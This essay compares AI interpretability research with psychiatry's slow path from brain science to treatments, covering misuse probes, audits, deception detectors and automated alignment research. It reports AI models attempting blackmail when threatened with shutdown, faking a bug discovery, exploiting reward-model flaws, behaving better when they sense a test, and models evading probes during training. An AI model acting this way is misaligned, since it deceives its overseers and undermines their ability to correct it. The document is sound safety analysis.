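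Using a second language model to check every request for attacks can double the cost of running the system. A basic linear probe was much cheaper, but it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts because it averaged its score over all the tokens, and 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by scoring windows of ten tokens and taking the highest score.

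The chosen probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. This error rate gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, so it does not reflect the larger differences on difficult attacks. When another AI had disguised the request as a story, the probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%. When attacks were spread over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

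The two methods work best together. If the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to Flash, the combination costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error is also slightly lower, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may not be real.

Anthropic has built a similar system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during each conversation. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier, made from a smaller Claude model, also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring conversations without blocking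 them. Out of a million conversations, the probe would have passed about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would have refused about 500.

The clearest benefit was again that the new system cost about an eighth as much to run as a similar two-stage system without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise that its refusal rate of 0.05% is far below an early version's 0.38%. But the two-stage system without a probe refused only 0.036%, so the probe does not explain the improvement. There is also little evidence that the new system is harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the system without a probe. At the latter rate, they would have expected 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

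These probes are close to what psychiatrists wanted from brain scans, which was a cheap measurement that identifies individual cases. They work even though nobody has explained how the models represent a cyberattack or a weapon. Kramár and colleagues improved their probe by changing how it combined scores across tokens, and they used another AI system to search for better designs.

### Internal evidence in system cards

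Developers usually publish a *system card* when they release a model, reporting the tests they ran beforehand. These tests can mislead if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a check for this using steering, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and looked at whether it behaved worse.

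Anthropic has continued to use such methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that influenced the model's behaviour, and gave them names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". For Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, allthings.how reports that suppressing the representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Yet the model mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, so someone reading only those transcripts would have had little reason to distrust them.

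Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed experiment of this kind in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, translates an activation into words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

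which is the effect of a small change in that layer's activations $h_\ell$ on the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

Researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where the model manages a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model processed the emails, the lens produced words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments that indicate an artificial situation. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

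The fall from 71% to 3% is a check of target engagement, and the change in behaviour shows that the target mattered. But the model still declined to attempt blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, often for ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on detecting the test. Removing so many directions may also have disturbed other processing.

The lens can also show signs of misbehaviour before they appear in the model's text. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and started to insert a fake one that it could present as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. But Gurnee and colleagues selected these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the lens produces alarming words when nothing is wrong. The researchers also warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour entirely.

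Evidence from model internals has made Anthropic's audits more informative, but its influence on decisions is harder to see. The company released Opus 4.7 despite the result on deception. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the decisive evidence in that case was the models' behavior.

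### Searching for a hidden objective

When auditors examine a released model, nobody knows what they ought to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

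Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but the training data openly described the flaws, and searching it also worked. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of full access than for the value of interpretability. The teams also knew that they were looking for a problem, and they had no normal model to audit, so the exercise did not test whether they would raise false alarms.

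The Jacobian lens gave similar clues for a model trained to get high scores from flawed reward models, producing "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts. For another model, trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues already knew what these models had learned, which makes it easier to notice the relevant words.

### Persona directions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that *fine-tuning*, or further training, on a narrow set of bad examples could make models broadly harmful. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after such training. They found a feature they called a "toxic persona" because it was most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening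 this feature made a normal model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

The feature could also predict whether a model would misbehave in this way, so it might serve as an early warning. But Wang and colleagues found that developers can correct the misbehavior without it, by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found directions for specific traits without an autoencoder. They prompted a model to show *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, then prompted it not to, and took the difference between the average activations as the direction for that trait. They did the same for malice and for making up facts. They then fine-tuned two small models on many datasets and measured how far each dataset moved the model along each direction.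 This shift correlated with how strongly the model displayed the trait afterwards (r = 0.76 to 0.97).

For comparison, the largest replicated correlation between a brain measure and a trait in the main study by Marek and colleagues was 0.16. The comparison favors interpretability, because many of the datasets were designed to produce these traits, so the models differed far more than people usually do.

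The same team also used the directions to keep models from learning bad traits during fine-tuning. They added a trait's direction during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait from the data, and stopped adding it afterwards. The resulting models showed less of the trait and kept most of their general ability.

Gurnee and colleagues used a finding about a model's internals to design a new way of training it. They had evidence that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say later. If so, changing what it would say on reflection should also change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained it on that behaviour. Removing the representations that the training had added largely undid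 the improvement. This is the closest of these results to designing a drug from a mechanism, but it is still an experiment.

### Fixing alignment failures automatically

AI systems can now also look for fixes to alignment failures by trial and error. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again.

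The agents produced 1,601 methods. On all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also beat ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems where they had proposed any, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Interpretability contributed little to this work. Its one clear contribution was to the fixes for jailbreaks, which combined ordinary safety training with editing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. The main results do not separate the effects of the editing and the training. For most of the other problems, the agents relied on established training methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The programs that checked for cheating read the agents' code and written reasoning, not their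 activations.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and was allowed to change only the training data, not the model's internals. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This approach covers only failures that researchers can already measure, because a hidden objective that no test detects would give such agents no score to improve.

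### Which methods are in use

The table sorts uses and not methods, because sparse autoencoders belong in more than one group.

| Group | Use | How did the alternatives compare? | Years from method to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Probes that screen for misuse | A language model reading the text is more accurate on hard cases but costs far more | About 9 |
| Routine use (Anthropic) | Suppressing representations of being tested in pre-release audits | Reading transcripts can miss the problem | About 2 |
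| Routine use (Anthropic) | Sparse autoencoder features in pre-release audits | Unclear | At most 3 |
| Experiments only | Finding an implanted objective | Searching the training data also worked | – |
| Experiments only | Persona directions that predict or reduce bad traits | Retraining on harmless examples also repaired the damage | – |
| Experiments only | Training a model to reflect on ethical principles | Unclear | – |
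| Experiments only | Editing the refusal direction to resist jailbreaks | Unclear, because the agents combined it with safety training | – |
| Tried without advantage | Sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests | Linear probes did better | – |
| Tried without advantage | Sparse autoencoders for finding flaws in datasets | Simpler methods did about as well | – |

Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, about nine years before Google and Anthropic tested them on real traffic. Some of that delay arose because no chatbot in 2016 was capable enough to need screening for help with weapons. Researchers first applied steering and sparse autoencoders to language models in roughly their present form in 2023, and Anthropic was using steering in its audits by September 2025 and sparse autoencoders by April 2026. All three methods reached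 use faster than suvorexant, the faster of the two orexin drugs, which was approved 16 years after the discovery of orexin. But a company can try a new audit method without first proving to a regulator that it is safe and effective.

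## Whether psychiatry's record is a guide to interpretability

Psychiatry's translational gap could be a warning for interpretability. Several people have compared interpretability with neuroscience or medicine, but nobody seems to have set out the full argument from psychiatry's record of treatments. A reconstruction would go like this:

1. Better instruments gave neuroscientists a lot of knowledge about the brain but led to few new psychiatric treatments.
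2. The main reason is that knowing the parts of a very complex system rarely tells anyone which change would make it behave better.
3. Large AI models are complex in the same way.
4. Interpretability researchers are mostly gathering the same kind of knowledge about models.
5. Therefore, expect interpretability to yield safety interventions slowly, however quickly the discoveries come.

The first premise is mostly right about depression and schizophrenia, but the orexin drugs are a large exception if it is applied to brain disorders in general. The second is weaker, because long trials, cautious companies and vague diagnoses also slowed psychiatry, and a company retraining a chatbot doesn't face these obstacles in the same form. The more of the gap they explain, the less the gap implies about AI. The third and fourth premises depend on how similar brains and models are as things to study,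 and people who have worked on both disagree about that.

### Earlier comparisons

The closest published comparison is probably *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports that several interpretability methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It mentions the criticism that fMRI has had "little clinical relevance", but it is mainly about false discoveries. False discoveries are only part of psychiatry's problem, since the genetic findings in schizophrenia are real and still haven't produced a drug.

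Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, compares interpretability with anatomy after 1543, when Vesalius published accurate descriptions of the body. Doctors did not have a systematic practice of diagnosis and treatment until the late nineteenth century. "We can image the brain. We cannot yet practice neurology", he writes of AI. He proposes naming and classifying the disorders of AI models, and admits that his proposed treatments are entirely theoretical. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) had already proposed diagnosing and treating AI misbehaviour as psychiatrists treat mental disorders. Both papers use medicine as a model, but psychiatry's experience with the DSM suggests some caution, because agreeing on names for disorders did not reveal their causes.

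### Complete access to a model

Peter Park's forum essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) cites a different warning from neuroscience, the Human Brain Project. The $1.6 billion project aimed to simulate the brain from its neurons up, and within about a year hundreds of neuroscientists had protested that it was a waste of money. Park thinks it failed because no shortcut can predict what a brain will do. He expects the same to be true of advanced AI, and argues that the surest way to find out how such a system behaves is to run it.

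A commenter called Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, replied by listing reasons why models should be much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a model's exact wiring, learning rule and training data. They can read every activation at once without error, change any of them, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice, then record noisy data from a tiny fraction of their neurons.

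These large advantages remove some of the obstacles that held psychiatry back. Brain imaging needs big samples partly because people differ so much. A researcher with two copies of a model can alter one, give both the same prompt and fix the random choices in how they pick words, so that any difference in output comes from her alteration. She still needs many prompts to learn whether the effect is general, but she can run them in hours. If the alteration makes the model worse, she can delete the copy without having harmed a patient.

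An interpretability researcher can experiment on the system she cares about, whereas psychiatric researchers had to rely on rats. But many interpretability studies use small models as stand-ins for large ones, which brings back some of the uncertainty about whether findings will transfer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes Google DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

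However, complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran video games. They could record every transistor and disable each one in turn. Disabling some of them stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. Those transistors do something much more basic than run that game, but a neuroscientist might be tempted to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, but the methods did not recover that knowledge. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post, objects that neuroscientists have done better with brains, where surgeons can evoke vivid experiences with small currents and researchers can erase particular memories in animals. That is a reasonable objection to treating the chip as typical, but the experiment still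 shows that perfect data don't guarantee understanding.

Jack Lindsey moved from computational neuroscience to Anthropic, where he leads a "psych team". In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), he said he had switched largely because "real neuroscience is just way too hard". But he added that even with complete access to language models, researchers "still don't really understand" what happens inside them.

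Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful because people designed and built neural networks, whereas biologists study systems that nobody designed. But training produces most of what is inside neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, therefore recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They describe CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake. Such a diagnosis is useful, but it does not by itself correct the fault.

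The best reply to Park is that safety may not require a complete explanation. Someone who knows roughly how a strong chess program works can predict that it will win without predicting its moves. Similarly, an auditor may only need to know whether a model is trying to deceive its users. This weakens the fourth premise, because researchers who look for a few specific warning signs are not trying to map the whole system.

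### A changing object of study

Neuroscientists have an easier job than interpretability researchers in one respect. Human brains work much as they did in 1990, so a discovery about orexin remains useful for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

How much the rapid turnover of models matters depends on how detailed the findings are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some algorithms stay fairly similar across training and model size, even when different components carry them out. It also reports that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that cover the same broader set of directions. A developer can quickly refit a probe to a new model, but a detailed catalogue of features is a bigger loss. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet,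 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Rapid turnover therefore favours methods that take little work to redo over detailed catalogues.

Training can also make a detector unreliable, a problem psychiatry doesn't share because nobody trains patients' brains to change their biomarker results. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and trains the model to get lower scores on it. The model might become more honest, or it might come to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect, and the score would fall in both cases. The developer can keep the probe out of training, but choosing the version of the model with the lowest score applies a weaker form of the same pressure.

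An AI system's behaviour may change without any change to the model itself. Jeong describes an AI agent whose instructions included a file describing its personality. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes. Its weights stayed the same, so inspecting them would not have revealed these changes. Researchers would have had to monitor the agent's activations while it was working, or read the file.

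### Deception has no wakefulness test

Takeda could tell within weeks whether its narcolepsy drug worked, because everyone agreed on how to measure wakefulness. Deception by an AI model is more like depression, in that no comparable measure of it exists. A false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, since the model may be mistaken or writing fiction, and a true statement can deceive if it leaves out something important. Researchers who build a detector therefore have to decide which cases count as deception, and a detector that works under one definition may fail under another.

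Researchers can create a known case of deception by training a model to deceive, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective, and then check whether a method finds it. But a model trained to deceive is a stand-in, a bit like a rat in a swimming test for antidepressants. It may differ from a model that learned to deceive on its own, so a detector that works on the first may miss the second.

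Serious AI accidents could become more common even if interpretability is helping, so counting them would not be a reliable test either. In a passage that the Good Science Project quotes, Insel noted that overdose deaths had tripled while scientists were identifying the neuroanatomy of addiction. Like the suicide rate, overdose deaths are a poor measure of the science. Lindsey describes a similar problem with AI. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but people give more capable models more freedom, so a model that misbehaves half as often can still do more damage.

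### Reading a state and changing it

The methods of the two fields are sometimes nearly identical. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier on activity across many small volumes of the brain. Both methods can find information that the system never uses. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could tell what kind of object people were looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicted how people would classify the object. Language models likewise encode properties of sentences that they don't need for the task they learned.

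*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in a review, and a probe can use that. The paper recommends using random networks as controls, which is easy to do with models, but researchers have no way to do the same with brains.

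Steering and similar interventions can show whether a model uses some information, but the results can mislead. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. If researchers briefly silence one brain region, the birds immediately stop singing properly, but if they destroy the region permanently, the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other parts of the circuit, which made the region look more essential than it was. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components in the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

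One safety concern is that a model might have several routes to the same bad behaviour. Blocking one would then achieve little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the blocked route had never mattered. Neuroscientists have addressed this problem by combining interventions. In mice preparing to move, activity in a motor area recovered after researchers briefly silenced it on one side of the brain, but did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. Interpretability researchers can combine interventions on a much larger scale, but the number of possible combinations still limits them. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs, and some behaviours may depend on three or more components.

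### Proxies that move while the outcome does not

Aticaprant raised activity in the brain's reward system, but patients' depression didn't improve any more than on placebo. An AI developer could similarly suppress a direction associated with deception, see a deception probe's score fall, and wrongly assume that the model had become honest.

She could usually discover the mistake much faster than Johnson & Johnson did, by testing the model's behaviour the same afternoon. That works for faults that show up in tests, such as flattery or bad code, but not for a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test and deceives people only when getting caught looks unlikely. One person who replied to Park asked how anyone could discover this from behaviour without giving the model a real chance to do harm. Interpretability would be most valuable in this case, but researchers also have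 the least chance here of checking their proxy against the outcome.

### Many small causes

Hendrycks and Hiscott give the fullest defence of the third premise. They argue that an AI model, like the weather or the brain, consists of huge numbers of parts with countless weak connections, so its behaviour can't be reduced to a simple mechanism. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave almost everything out. It will often omit rare cases, which tend to be the dangerous ones.

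Schizophrenia presents a similar problem because it has hundreds of small genetic influences. But a complex system can have a simple point of intervention, such as orexin in narcolepsy or the refusal direction in language models. We don't know whether deception has one, and it may not, since there are many ways to deceive.

Hendrycks and Hiscott partly accept this. They object to tracing mechanisms neuron by neuron and recommend working with patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Their statement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" therefore applies to only part of the field as this report defines it, and it predates Google's and Anthropic's reported results with misuse probes. It is still a fair warning about the most ambitious work.

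### Simple methods that work without understanding

Doctors used lithium and chlorpromazine successfully without knowing how they worked, and AI developers mostly fix their models without knowing the internal mechanism either. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts recounts that people noticed this from its behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by improving the training and the instructions it gives the model. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts defends interpretability, but in August 2025 he conceded that he could not yet point to a success story in safety. Anthropic reported its steering check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later.

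If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as models are used in more demanding situations. Psychiatry offers some support for investing before the need is urgent, since researchers who used the drugs of the 1950s as templates mostly found similar drugs.

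### Detecting rare deception

Suppose that researchers do build a very good detector. It catches 99% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones, and 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098,$$

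or about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 honest output in 10,000.

The same arithmetic limits a brain scan for a rare disorder, but false alarms usually do less harm in AI. A psychiatrist who acts on one may give a healthy person years of unnecessary medication. A developer can pass the 10,098 flagged outputs, about 1% of the total, to a slower and more expensive check. If the second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about half of the outputs it flags will be deceptive. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, both checks could wrongly flag a story about a liar.

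It would also be hard to know that the detector catches 99% of deceptive outputs. If it caught every one of about 300, researchers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99%. If 1 in 10,000 outputs were deceptive, they would have to search about 3 million to find that many, and they would need some other way of recognising deception. They could use artificial examples instead, but they would have to assume that real deception looks the same inside the model.

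### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic a goal that interpretability should be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, correct them through training, and then scan it again, as a doctor might do before and after prescribing a drug. Psychiatrists wanted to use brain scans in much the same way and still can't.

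Amodei acknowledged that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". He was in a hurry because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If he is right, interpretability could develop far faster than psychiatry and still not be ready before such AI arrives.

By late 2026, Anthropic was routinely using interpretability in its audits and had trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. But the goal, to "reliably detect most model problems", is much more demanding. To show that it had been met, researchers would need to know roughly how many problems a model has, including the ones they missed. They can count the problems they deliberately put into a model, but not the unknown ones in a released model. The public evidence falls well short of the goal, although the deadline has not passed.

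In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda doubts that any method will soon be highly reliable. He suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argues that people who distrust behavioural tests should be just as strict about interpretability, because its tools also make errors and miss things. He would combine several imperfect methods, and he thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning is probably an easier place to start. If the methods fail in different ways, a deceptive model would have to get past all of them.

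Nanda makes an exception for research done by AI systems, saying he can't predict what a very large number of capable automated researchers might discover. Psychiatry never had anything similar, so its history offers little guidance here, which is a good reason not to apply its timetable to AI. But automated researchers would still need a trustworthy way to score a deception detector in order to build a better one.
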